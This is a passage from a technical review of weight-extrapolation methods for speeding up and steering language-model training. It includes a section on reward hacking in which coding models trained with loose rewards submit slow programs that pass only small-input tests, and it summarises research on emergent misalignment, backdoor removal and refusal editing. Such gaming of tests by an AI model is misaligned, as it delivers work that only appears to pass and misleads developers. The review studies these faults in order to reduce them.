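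Extrapolating the weights in one long jump lets errors build up, so Wang and colleagues also alternated jumps with training. In one schedule, they trained for 20 steps, moved the weights as far as another 100 steps would at the same rate, then repeated. The model passed 38% on the 2024 AIME after 180 training steps, 6.1 times fewer than the 1,100 ordinary training took. A more cautious schedule, which alternated 100 training steps with a jump equivalent to 100 steps, reached 40% with 1.6 times fewer training steps than ordinary training.

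The saving is measured in training steps rather than hours, and it depends heavily on the accuracy a developer wants. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for equal numbers of real training steps.

| Real steps | Ordinary training | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.1 | 43.8 |
| 400 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
| 800 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| 1,200 | 45.8 | 46.8 |

By this measure, 400 steps with extrapolation nearly match 1,200 without it. Extrapolation raised mathematics scores at all four step counts but lowered the coding score at two of them. The 400-step run also used a different schedule from the others, with 300 steps of training, an extrapolation equivalent to 600 steps, and then more training. If the researchers chose this schedule after seeing the results, the advantage is somewhat overstated.

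Raising the learning rate does not have the same effect as extrapolation. A tenfold increase lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 32%, because it enlarged the noise in every update along with the useful part. Extrapolation adds up many updates before scaling them up, which cancels some of that noise.

### One component of each weight matrix

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) simplify the weight difference before extrapolating it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of components σuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and σ is the component's size. Each component has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of one row. Storing one component of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,193 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

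Cai and colleagues took the difference between each trained weight matrix and its base version, kept only the largest component, scaled it to the length of the full difference, and added it to the base model. After reinforcement learning, the simplified models kept an average of 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The same method kept only 2.5% on MATH500 after SFT and 62% after DPO on mathematics problems. The DPO result suggests that reducing a preference-training step to one component per matrix would discard much of what the model learned.

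Their extrapolation method, AlphaRL, works as follows:

1. For each weight matrix, find the largest component of the difference at several early checkpoints, and multiply its vector u by the component's size.
2. Fit a linear relation between these scaled vectors and the checkpoints' accuracy on MATH500, expressed as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy.
3. Use the relation to calculate the vector that corresponds to a share of 1.
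4. Combine that vector with v and add the result to the base model.

This fit relates weights to accuracy, while the other methods relate them to the training step. It also appears to need the accuracy of the finished model, which a developer who wants to skip the rest of the run would have to estimate.

The claimed speed-up of up to 2.5 times comes from applying AlphaRL after 40% of training. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with three algorithms.

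| Algorithm | 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

Extrapolation recovered nearly all of the remaining gain with DAPO, about two-thirds with GRPO and about half with RLOO. The GRPO model reached 96% of the final accuracy, but it was already at 88% before extrapolation, so the method looks stronger when measured by final accuracy than by remaining gain. The test benchmarks included MATH500, whose scores had also been used for fitting.

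AlphaRL also worked on a very different task, the simplified card game Kuhn poker. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by having it play against itself. At 40% of training, extrapolation raised its win rate against a Gemini model from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% after the full run.

### A learned forecast

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, tested whether straight lines predict later checkpoints. They took the largest component of each matrix's difference at the first ten checkpoints, fitted lines to its values, and extended the lines to the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² on those five checkpoints was below zero, meaning the lines predicted the true values less accurately than a constant equal to their average.

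Their alternative, NExt, uses the run to learn the shape of the path. It trains with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and, for each original matrix, trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. Chen and colleagues found that the largest component dominates the weight difference more under LoRA than under full training. This is partly because their LoRA updates can have at most 64 components per matrix, while a full update can have thousands.

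NExt trains the model for 150 steps and saves a checkpoint every ten. A small neural network then learns to predict the change in the weights over the next 50 steps, given the change since the start of training and the change since the previous checkpoint. The method multiplies the predicted change by 1.5, adds it to the last checkpoint, and trains for another 100 steps. It runs 250 actual training steps, 37.5% fewer than the 400 in the comparison run. For a 3-billion-parameter model, time on the same server fell from 18.7 hours to 11.7.

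Chen and colleagues also tested AlphaRL and Wang and colleagues' alternating method, which was originally called RL-Extra. The table gives average mathematics accuracy for four Qwen2.5 models. The averages cover two tests for the two smaller models and five for the two larger ones.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary, 250 steps | Ordinary, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 | RL-Extra, 250 | NExt, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
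| 1.5B | 11.9 | 18.9 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| 3B | 23.5 | 29.5 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 7B | 19.1 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| 14B | 20.8 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 28.3 |

NExt matched the 400-step runs in all four cases. Its leads of 0.2 to 0.6 points are too small to show that it was better, but the claimed saving only requires a match. The two linear methods did not speed up training here. RL-Extra performed about as well as ordinary training with the same number of steps, and AlphaRL did worse on three of the four models. This shows that the reported savings don't carry over automatically, but it doesn't refute the original results, because researchers have less reason to tune rival methods carefully.

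The experiments also don't establish that NExt succeeds because its predictor is nonlinear. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed LoRA or either of the two inputs, but they did not test a version that replaced only the neural network with a straight line. The further training after extrapolation probably contributes too. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 18.8% just after extrapolation to 21.6% after the final 100 steps.

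### One line through every checkpoint

RELEX, the method proposed in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, fits a straight line using every checkpoint from the start of a run. For each weight matrix, it does the following:

1. Subtract the starting weights from those at every observed step.
2. Write each difference as one long row of numbers and stack the rows in order.
3. Use SVD to find the single direction that accounts for most of the stack, and discard the rest.
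4. Calculate how far each checkpoint lies along that direction, and fit a straight line to these distances against the training step.
5. Extend the line to the target step and move the starting weights that far along the direction.

In an invented example with two weights, one grows steadily and the other only fluctuates. The table shows each weight's change since the start of training, in arbitrary units.

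| Step | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | −1 |
| 75 | 6 | 1 |
| 300, from step 75 alone | 24 | 4 |
| 300, with RELEX | 23.9 | 1.8 |

Extrapolating from the last checkpoint multiplies that checkpoint's fluctuation by four. RELEX keeps the steady change and removes more than half of the error in the second weight.

The experiments trained three pretrained Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, so θ0 here is a raw pretrained model. RELEX predicted the weights at step 500 from the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest. The table gives MATH accuracy in percent, with the other methods limited to the same steps.

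| Model | θ0 | ExPO | AlphaRL | Two-checkpoint line | RELEX | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.5 |

RELEX did at least as well as full training on the two smaller models and came within about a point of it on the largest. Averaged over MATH and five other mathematics tests, RELEX scored 30.0% and 43.0% on the smaller models and 46.2% on the largest. Full training scored 28.4%, 42.3% and 47.1% on the same models, and ExPO scored 27.2%, 39.8% and 41.7%. Several of the five other tests are small competitions, where solving one more problem can raise a score by several points.

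Much of the gain came during the observed steps. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the RELEX prediction for step 100, only 25 steps past the observed window, scored 67.8%. Accuracy had risen by nearly 20 points by then, and extending the prediction to step 500 added another 3.8. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the later steps added six points.

ExPO and the two-checkpoint line use the same arithmetic when both start at θ0, so the difference between their results must come from the choice of starting checkpoint or strength rather than the formula. The RELEX experiments gave ExPO a fixed strength. Searching for one, as Zheng and colleagues do, would make a fairer baseline.

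The main comparison favored RELEX by using, for each model, the window that scored best at step 500 out of the four the paper reports (50, 75, 100 and 125 steps). On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the other windows gave 70.4% to 70.9%, about the same as the two-checkpoint line. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the worst window gave 83.7%, still above both ExPO and the two-checkpoint line.

Longer forecasts were much less reliable. When RELEX observed 50 steps, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500 in the detailed results, although the abstract reports continued improvement up to step 1,000. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 84.7% to 22.7%, but scored 85.6% with a 125-step window. The 4-billion-parameter model instead did worse with a longer window, falling to 78.3% with the shortest and 50.9% with the longest. These results don't provide a rule for choosing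 a window, so a developer would need to test several on held-out problems.

### Whether projection removes noise

The paper attributes its gains to noise removal. In one representative matrix, the main direction accounted for 81% of the variation captured by the first five directions. The checkpoints moved steadily along it but erratically along the other four. Extrapolation would enlarge those erratic movements, so discarding them should help.

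The table shows the paper's results from changing one part of the method at a time. Each version predicted step 500 of the 1.5-billion-parameter run from the first 75 steps.

| Version | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| RELEX | 71.6 |
| line fitted to the raw weights | 70.7 |
| five directions instead of one | 70.6 |
| ten directions | 70.5 |
| cubic curve instead of a line | 0.1 |
| neural network instead of a line | 72.1 |

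The cubic curve shows that a flexible formula can fail badly outside the data used to fit it. The neural network did slightly better than the line at steps 300 and 500 and slightly worse at the other three steps tested, so the main reason to use a line is its simplicity. Using one direction worked better than using five, ten or the raw weights at every target step, but by at most 1.6 points.

Projection can remove only fluctuations around the path. The main direction is estimated from noisy training steps, and any noise in that estimate remains. Fitting the earlier checkpoints as well as the last one improves the estimate if each checkpoint fluctuates independently around a line, as in the two-weight example. It adds nothing if random changes accumulate from one step to the next, because the last checkpoint then already contains everything useful about the average rate of change. Real training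 probably has both kinds of noise, which would fit the modest gains in the table.

### What the measurements of linearity mean

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things.

| Work | What it fits | Against | Reported R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | individual weights | training step, within a run | median 0.73–0.87 |
| Cai and colleagues | largest component of each matrix | accuracy | average 0.91 |
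| Chen and colleagues | largest component of each matrix | training step, on later checkpoints | below 0 for more than half |
| *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* | distance along the main direction over time | training step, within a run | above 0.98 for most matrices |

"Rank 1" also has two meanings here. Cai, Chen and their colleagues use it for a single weight difference reduced to one component, σuvᵀ, while in RELEX it describes a stack of differences over time. The RELEX direction is a whole matrix of changes, and that matrix can have any rank. A run could therefore follow a straight path with updates of higher rank, or have rank-1 updates that keep changing direction.

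Under LoRA, the path of a model's weights can bend even when the trained parameters move in straight lines. LoRA's weight update is the product of two trained matrices, one of which normally starts at zero. If both matrices change at a constant rate, their product includes a term that grows with the square of the number of steps.

Chen and colleagues' negative R² values, apparently the clearest evidence against linearity, may be weaker evidence than they look because R² is a very strict measure over a short stretch of training. For example, a value might rise from 1.0 to 1.4 over five checkpoints, in steps of 0.1, while the forecast is always 0.2 too high. The forecast has the right slope and is off by 14% to 20%, yet its R² is −1. A developer might still find it useful. Reporting the errors relative to the total weight change would show how much they matter.

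A run can have a high R² even if its weight changes have no trend. If training only added independent random changes to the weights, the stack of differences would still have one dominant direction, because there are far more weights than steps. That direction would account for about 84% of the variation captured by the first five, and a straight line would fit the distances along it with an R² of about 0.96. The RELEX measurements of 81% and above 0.98 are therefore close to what pure noise would produce.

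The same calculation applies to the forecast from 75 steps. In the next table, the cosine compares the directions of the predicted and actual weight changes, and the length ratio compares their sizes. Both would be 1 if the run followed a straight line exactly.

| Measure | Step 100, measured | Step 100, pure noise | Step 500, measured | Step 500, pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
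| Length ratio | 1.26 | 1.17 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

Most of the distance the weights moved in this run could be accumulated noise. But noise alone would not raise MATH accuracy, so some part of the change, perhaps a small one, must be consistent and useful. RELEX apparently extrapolates enough of that part to match the real run's accuracy, though it doesn't predict the weights that training would have reached.

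The measurements on individual weights are better evidence of a steady trend. A single quantity that changes purely at random has an average R² of about 0.44 when fitted against time, close to the 0.43 that Wang and colleagues found for SFT. All their RLVR runs had R² values well above that. They studied different models and left out weights that stayed constant, so their result can be right even if the RELEX run was mostly noise.

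Testing extrapolation on the completed part of a run is a more direct check than these R² values, which do not show how far a developer can extrapolate. After 300 steps, a developer could extrapolate from step 150 to step 300 and compare the predicted model with the real checkpoint on held-out problems. If the predicted model is clearly worse, a jump to step 900 is hard to justify. If it does as well, a cautious next step is to extrapolate a short way and then return to training, which limits the harm from a wrong forecast.

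## Extrapolating between two training runs to change one behaviour

Extrapolating past an aligned checkpoint enlarges every change that training made, including unwanted ones. To change one behaviour, a developer can train two models from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings but different rewards, and extrapolate from one trained model past the other. Changes common to both runs cancel out of the weight difference, so extrapolation leaves them at their original size and enlarges only the differences between the runs. This cancellation is useful here, although it made separately trained releases poor pairs for ExPO.

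Random variation doesn't cancel. If both runs pick up independent noise of equal size, the model at α = 1 has about 2.2 times as much noise as either trained model, so the change of reward has to move the weights enough to stand out from that noise.

### A reward that lets slow programs pass

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on competitive programming in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. (Their lead author, Kunhao Zheng of Meta, is not the Zheng who led the ExPO work.) A contest program must give the right output within time and memory limits. A brute-force program can pass tests with small inputs but run out of time on large ones.

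The experiment uses six rewards. Five of them give a program 1 if it passes every test whose input is shorter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise, with thresholds from 100 to 1,000,000 characters. The sixth gives 1 only if the program passes every test. Any program that scores 1 under a stricter reward also scores 1 under the looser ones, so loosening the reward only adds programs that fail on larger inputs.

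The researchers trained a separate model for each reward, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and using no KL penalty. The 32-billion-parameter models worked in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with Python tools, and agentic coding in a terminal with access to files. The 7-billion-parameter models only reasoned. The researchers then ran all the models' submissions on the full LiveCodeBench tests. Each submission was classed as correct, over a resource limit, a correctness failure (a wrong answer or a crash), or a format error (no readable program).

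The next table gives results in percent for the 32-billion-parameter models that only reasoned, averaged over three training runs per reward. The failure rates are for hard problems, and the last column covers the whole benchmark.

| Tests counted by the reward | Resource-limit failures | Correctness failures | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs up to 1,000 characters | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 37.5 ± 0.7 | 61.7 ± 0.5 |
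| all | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 49.0 ± 3.3 | 61.6 ± 0.2 |

The strict reward halved the number of slow programs, but wrong programs became more common and the share of problems solved stayed the same. This trade-off appeared only near the limit of a model's ability. The larger model showed it on hard problems, while the smaller model already showed it on medium ones.

Some programs that run out of time are also wrong, which could distort these figures. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues therefore reran the slow programs with 100 times the time limit, and between 16% and 40% passed every test. A judge model assessed most of the rest. In all, 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures turned out to be wrong, depending on the setting and reward, but the shape of the trade-off did not change.

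Two problems show how the models differ. One is to find the largest palindrome of a given length that is divisible by a given digit. In the published example, the loose-reward model tested its brute-force program on a large input and submitted it even after it timed out. The strict-reward model got the same timeout and switched to a faster algorithm that passed. The other problem is to simulate falling bars. The loose-reward model fell back on a slow simulation and succeeded in all five attempts, while the strict-reward model failed all five. In the published example, it failed by revising a fast method that was wrong.

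A loose reward can also arise by accident. An older training set, CodeContests, has more tests than the one used here but few long inputs. Training on it led to resource-limit failures on 28.9% of hard problems, compared with 15.8% for the newer set.

### Past the strict model

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues measure position from the loose-reward model, so their coefficient α is γ here. In this section, γ = 0 is the loose-reward model, not the SFT checkpoint both runs started from. The table covers the larger models with Python tools on hard problems.

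| γ | α | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | past the loose-reward model | more slow programs, fewer wrong ones, solve rate nearly unchanged |
| 0 | −1 | loose-reward model | many slow programs |
| 1 | 0 | strict-reward model | fewer slow programs, more wrong ones |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | past the strict-reward model | fewer slow programs still, more wrong ones, solve rate nearly unchanged |
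| far outside 0 to 1 | far from −1 to 0 | either extreme | format errors rise sharply and the solve rate falls |

Most of the format errors came from models that ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. Agentic coding followed the trend most closely. Results for reasoning alone were more scattered and broke down sooner, and the smaller model had a narrower usable range.

The trend also has a limit, because a failure rate cannot fall below zero. In the reasoning runs above, the stricter reward lowered resource-limit failures by 8.6 points, to 8.7%. A second step of the same size would bring them to about zero, so a linear trend could not continue much past α = 1 for that pair.

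Extrapolation also made correct programs faster. At α = 1, on the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict-reward model's (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict-reward model's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's program was faster 71% of the time, and 1.30 times as fast on average. The 1.30 figure is probably too high, because choosing problems on which one model happened to be slow favours the other. The comparison also leaves out every problem that extrapolation caused the model to fail, and α = 1 is outside the range in which the solve rate stayed nearly flat.

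A judge model attributed 47.9% of the clear speed-ups to better algorithms or data structures and 32.7% to faster input and output or similar savings.

Although the solve rate is flat, models at different positions solve different problems. Along the whole line, they solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every position, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some. Dividing 250 attempts among five models on the line raised the share of hard problems solved at least once by 3.3% over the best single model. However, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues chose those five using their results on the same problems. On newer problems, a group chosen in advance helped only when it could make many attempts.

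The weight difference looks unlike those Cai and colleagues found in single reinforcement learning runs, where one component of each matrix produced nearly all the benefit. Its ten largest components account for only 10% to 19% of the squared change. Although the change is spread almost evenly over the 64 layers, swapping the middle 32 between the two models transferred the full shift from slow programs to wrong ones, while swapping the outer layers had almost no effect. Extrapolating only the middle layers might therefore give the same control with fewer format errors, but this is untested.

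### Worsening a model on purpose

Based on these results, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues propose a way to reduce reward hacking. A developer trains one model with a loose reward, to exaggerate an unwanted behaviour, and another with a strict reward. The developer then takes the difference between the two models' weights and extrapolates past the strict-reward model.

Extrapolating between two runs requires a known fault, a reward that can encourage the fault without changing much else, and a second full training run. For the larger model in the reasoning setting, one run used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. After that, any point on the line through the two models' weights can be computed without more training.

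The method also replaces some time and memory failures with incorrect programs. Of the hard problems on which the model trained with the loosest reward ran out of time or memory, 43.7% became correctness failures under the strictest reward. Extrapolation continues this shift, so it suits a developer who would rather have a wrong program than a slow one. Giving partial credit for each threshold passed left the models on the same trade-off curve. Showing the model its failed programs and their test statistics during training did better. In the larger model's reasoning setting, this reduced both kinds of failure, and the model solved 62.6% of all problems, compared with 61.2% for extra attempts without that information.

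Extrapolating past a pair of models can also work badly even when interpolating between them works well. In a side experiment, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues paired a model trained to succeed on its first attempt with one trained to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Performance changed smoothly across mixtures of the two, but going past either model by half the difference between their weights made performance worse on both single attempts and 100 attempts.

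The closest parallel comes from image classifiers. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) start with a model damaged by bad training data. They fine-tune it briefly on more data with the same kind of fault, then move the damaged model's weights in the opposite direction to the change this produced. This extrapolates from the worsened model past the damaged one, and it needs neither the original training data nor a clean model.

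The method worked best on backdoors, where a small patch in the corner of an image makes the classifier choose the attacker's label. On a score that combines accuracy with resistance to the attack, the damaged models averaged 0, the corrected models averaged 90.3, and models trained on clean data averaged 94.5. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction had no effect. The method did less well on mislabelled clothing photographs, where it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while fine-tuning on correctly labelled images reached 71.6%. If a developer has examples of the right behaviour, ordinary training on them may work better than subtracting the wrong behaviour. Recovery was also weaker in networks without pretraining, which is consistent with other work on task arithmetic.

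### Traits, refusals and driving

For language models, the most direct evidence concerns personality traits. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared ways of subtracting a trait from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. One method subtracts the weight change produced by fine-tuning a model to show the trait. Contrastive weight steering uses the difference in weights between two models fine-tuned in opposite directions. Their own method needs no fine-tuning and computes the direction to subtract from the model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. In the table, lower trait scores are better.

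| Version | Evil | GSM8K | Hallucination | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 95.4 | 77.1 | 97.5 | 77.1 |
| fine-tuned direction | 8.6 | 75.9 | 26.0 | 75.6 |
| contrastive weight steering | 1.6 | 77.2 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| training-free direction | 0.5 | 76.7 | 1.9 | 78.5 |

Subtraction can remove most of a trait that a judge model can recognise. The contrastive method, which most resembles the proposal, removed most of the "evil" trait without reducing the model's mathematical ability. It suppressed hallucination almost as well, but destroyed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. The model's MMLU score fell by only four points, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

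Confining the edit to part of the network can reduce such side effects. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply, then added a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights to the original. For requests about crime, editing one type of layer throughout Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals from 42.2% to 86.0%, but the model also refused 15.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.2%. When they trained and edited only the weights that most affected refusal, less than 5% of the model, the model refused 83.6% of the harmful requests and 2.6% of the harmless ones.

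Extrapolating along the line between two trained models doesn't always work. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) generate dangerous traffic scenarios for testing driving software. From one pretrained model of vehicle movement, they trained an aggressive copy that mainly seeks collisions and a realistic copy that mainly seeks plausible driving. Mixing the two gave smooth control, but extrapolating past either copy sharply reduced performance.

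Adding multiples of each copy's own change from the pretrained model, as Liu does for helpfulness and harmlessness, was much more stable. The formulas suggest a reason. Going past the aggressive copy along the line gives

θ0 + (1 + α)Δ_aggressive − αΔ_realistic

which subtracts some of what the other copy learned about plausible driving. With two separate directions, a developer can add aggression without subtracting realism. The programming models were probably easier to extrapolate because their rewards apply one standard more or less strictly, whereas the driving models pursue conflicting goals.

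### Faults that are harder to see

Slow code is an unusually convenient form of reward hacking to study. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues knew the fault in advance, could loosen the reward gradually, could detect each failure by running the program, and had a strict reward that already discouraged it. A developer facing an undiscovered exploit has none of these advantages, and one who knows of a fault but can't fully check for it has only flawed rewards to compare. An experiment closer to that second case would extrapolate from the 100-character model past the 10,000-character one, then compare the result with the model trained on every test.

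Weight changes may also follow a straight line less closely when reward hacking is uncontrolled. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80 of training. The similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was about 0.8 in a run without reward hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with it. If the direction keeps turning as a model discovers an exploit, the difference between two final checkpoints may represent the exploit poorly.

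The difference can also capture the wrong property. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. The length of the responses in the training data largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost at once. A developer who extrapolated away from such a model might mostly change the length of its answers.

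*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that a direction that matters in a model's activations may have no simple counterpart in its weights. Removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning left no misaligned answers. Keeping the weight updates out of the same directions left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without any restriction. The two experiments trained different parts of the network, so the comparison isn't exact.

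If the fault is in a reward model, a developer may be able to correct it there, before it reaches the language model. *HARVE* (2026) estimates directions from pairs in which a reward model preferred an exploitative answer to a good one, then removes those directions from the vector that produces the reward model's score. This method also requires examples of the exploit.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that a behaviour written into a model's weights can fade under later fine-tuning. That fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average, and never more than 2%, even when the behaviour had largely returned to what it was before the edit. Comparing weights would therefore not reveal that the old behaviour had returned, so a developer who suppresses a fault this way would need to test for it again after any further training.

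## What the gains say about alignment training

ExPO improved all twelve finished models in its main test, and Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that existing aligned models could be better. That is one of three explanations for the gains. Training may stop too early on the line. Extrapolation may instead give a better model than further training would, because it extends the main direction of a training run and leaves out the faults and noise that later steps add. Or part of the gain may come from the reward models and language-model judges used to measure it. More than one explanation can be true of the same model, but they predict different results.

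| Explanation | Well-tuned ordinary training | People comparing answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| training stops short | matches extrapolation | prefer the extrapolated model |
| extrapolation gives a cleaner direction | falls behind extrapolation | prefer the extrapolated model |
| the measure favours extrapolation | may fall behind, but only on benchmarks | see little or no improvement |

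### Training that stops short

A KL penalty, a low learning rate and a small number of steps all keep the aligned checkpoint θ1 close to the starting checkpoint θ0. If they are the reason for the gains, extrapolation should help less as training proceeds. In the zephyr runs, the gain in reward did fall, from 2.23 after 10% of the steps to 0.15 at the end of training.

A theoretical result helps to explain why a fifth of the data could be enough. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model of preference learning the gain in true reward cannot exceed

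σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the model hasn't moved far enough to use what the comparisons contain. When the logarithm is smaller, moving further brings nothing.

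The 20% run saw about 12,000 comparisons and the full run about 61,000. Because M appears inside a logarithm, the short run's data limit is 93% of the full run's if p is 1, and 82% if p is 0.001. But before extrapolation, the 20% run had made only 52% of the full run's gain in reward. Its data could apparently support much more improvement than its few small steps had produced. The 93% and 82% figures are rough because the proof assumes independent, normally distributed rewards.

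This explanation fits finished models less well. Zheng and colleagues point out that the Princeton group had tuned its models carefully for each of the seven other algorithms, yet extrapolation raised the reward of 13 of those 14 models. A low starting reward was also a poor predictor of how much a model would gain. Among the models built on Mistral, the KTO model had the lowest reward (3.84) and gained nothing, while the IPO model started at 4.97 and gained 0.47. Among those built on Llama 3, the RRHF model had the lowest reward (3.02) and gained 0.13, while the CPO model started at 4.04 and gained 0.71.

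If training only stops short, ordinary training should be able to reach the same point as extrapolation. In the ExPO ablations, extra passes and higher learning rates left the 20% run well below its extrapolated reward. But those tests changed one setting at a time and never changed β, and the settings interact strongly. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters over a grid of learning rates and values of β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting led the worst by about 295 Elo points, enough to win about 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, and the worst settings ended below that checkpoint. A baseline trained with one recipe's defaults may therefore perform well below what ordinary training can achieve.

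The grid doesn't show that common recipes always move the weights too little. On Dolci, a recent open preference dataset, chat quality for the 4-billion-parameter model was best at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below the 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the zephyr runs. On UltraFeedback, which the zephyr runs used, the best rate was the highest tested, 4 × 10⁻⁶, eight times the zephyr rate. The UltraFeedback result is based on an average that includes mathematics and knowledge tests as well as chat, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the zephyr learning rate may well have been too low for UltraFeedback.

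### Lowering β and training again

Extrapolating output probabilities has the same effect as training with a weaker KL penalty, provided training reaches its optimum. If extrapolation only weakened the penalty, a developer could get the same benefit by lowering the penalty coefficient β and training again.

In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) ran real DPO training on the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B with seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002, and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. Standard DPO did best around β = 0.02, got sharply worse below that, and had lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. Their variant penalises a token in a rejected answer less when the penalty would also work against the preferred answers. It kept improving as β fell and averaged 47.8% at β = 0.002, higher than standard DPO at any β.

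Retraining with a much lower β can ruin a model, but this doesn't refute the idea that extrapolation acts like training with a weaker penalty, because the sweep covers far larger changes than ExPO makes to finished models. Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.002 corresponds to α = 9, and extrapolated outputs also break down at that strength. The highest α that Zheng and colleagues tried on the twelve released models was 0.5, which would lower β from 0.02 only to about 0.013.

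The learning rate also matters. The sweep used 10⁻⁵, five times the rate of the main DPO baseline in the same paper and 20 times that of the zephyr runs. Mahadik and colleagues trained on the same Dolci data, mostly at lower rates, and found that β = 0.01 gave the best average at every model size. In the GAW-PO sweep, standard DPO was already getting worse at that β. The two groups used different models, but the learning rate is a likely reason their results disagree. Since 0.01 was the lowest β that Mahadik and colleagues tried, a lower one might have done better.

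Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains why β and the learning rate are so hard to separate. Let ρ again be the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. The DPO loss pushes ρ upward with a force of βσ(−βρ), which at the start of training is β/2. Lowering β therefore weakens the penalty and the push at the same time. Suppose that training effectively stalls once the push drops below some small tolerance τ. Solving for ρ gives

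ρ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

for β above 2τ, and no movement at all below that. With the tolerance that Kruzhilov estimated for one set of runs, about 0.0006, the formula gives no movement at β = 0.001 and the most at about β = 0.0028. At β = 0.01 the model moves 59% as far as at the peak, and at β = 0.1 only 11% as far. The measured runs had the same shape: the KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and it hardly changed from zero at the smallest values. These runs used plain gradient descent. AdamW, the optimizer in the zephyr runs, rescales its steps and hides much of the effect unless β is very small.

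One of the GAW-PO controls suggests that distance from θ0 does not by itself destroy a model. Dutulescu and colleagues multiplied the penalty on every rejected token by 0.489, the average weight in their method, and trained at β = 0.002. The model's average score was 45.7%, whereas standard DPO had collapsed at the same β. Much of the damage evidently came from penalizing rejected answers too heavily. It is therefore fair to say that extrapolated outputs approximate those of a weaker penalty, but a DPO run with a smaller β may move the weights in a different direction from extrapolation, which keeps the direction that training found at a moderate β. Nobody appears to have extrapolated a model from either of these β sweeps and compared it with the models trained at neighbouring values of β.

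### A cleaner direction

If the only problem with alignment training were that it stopped too early, a longer run should be at least as good as a shorter one after extrapolation. The 20% zephyr run did beat the full run when both were extrapolated, which could mean the later steps did harm, but its lead was within the noise. The runs that differed in optimizer or data order are better evidence that stopping early isn't the only problem, because they had the same number of steps and still reached very different peaks.

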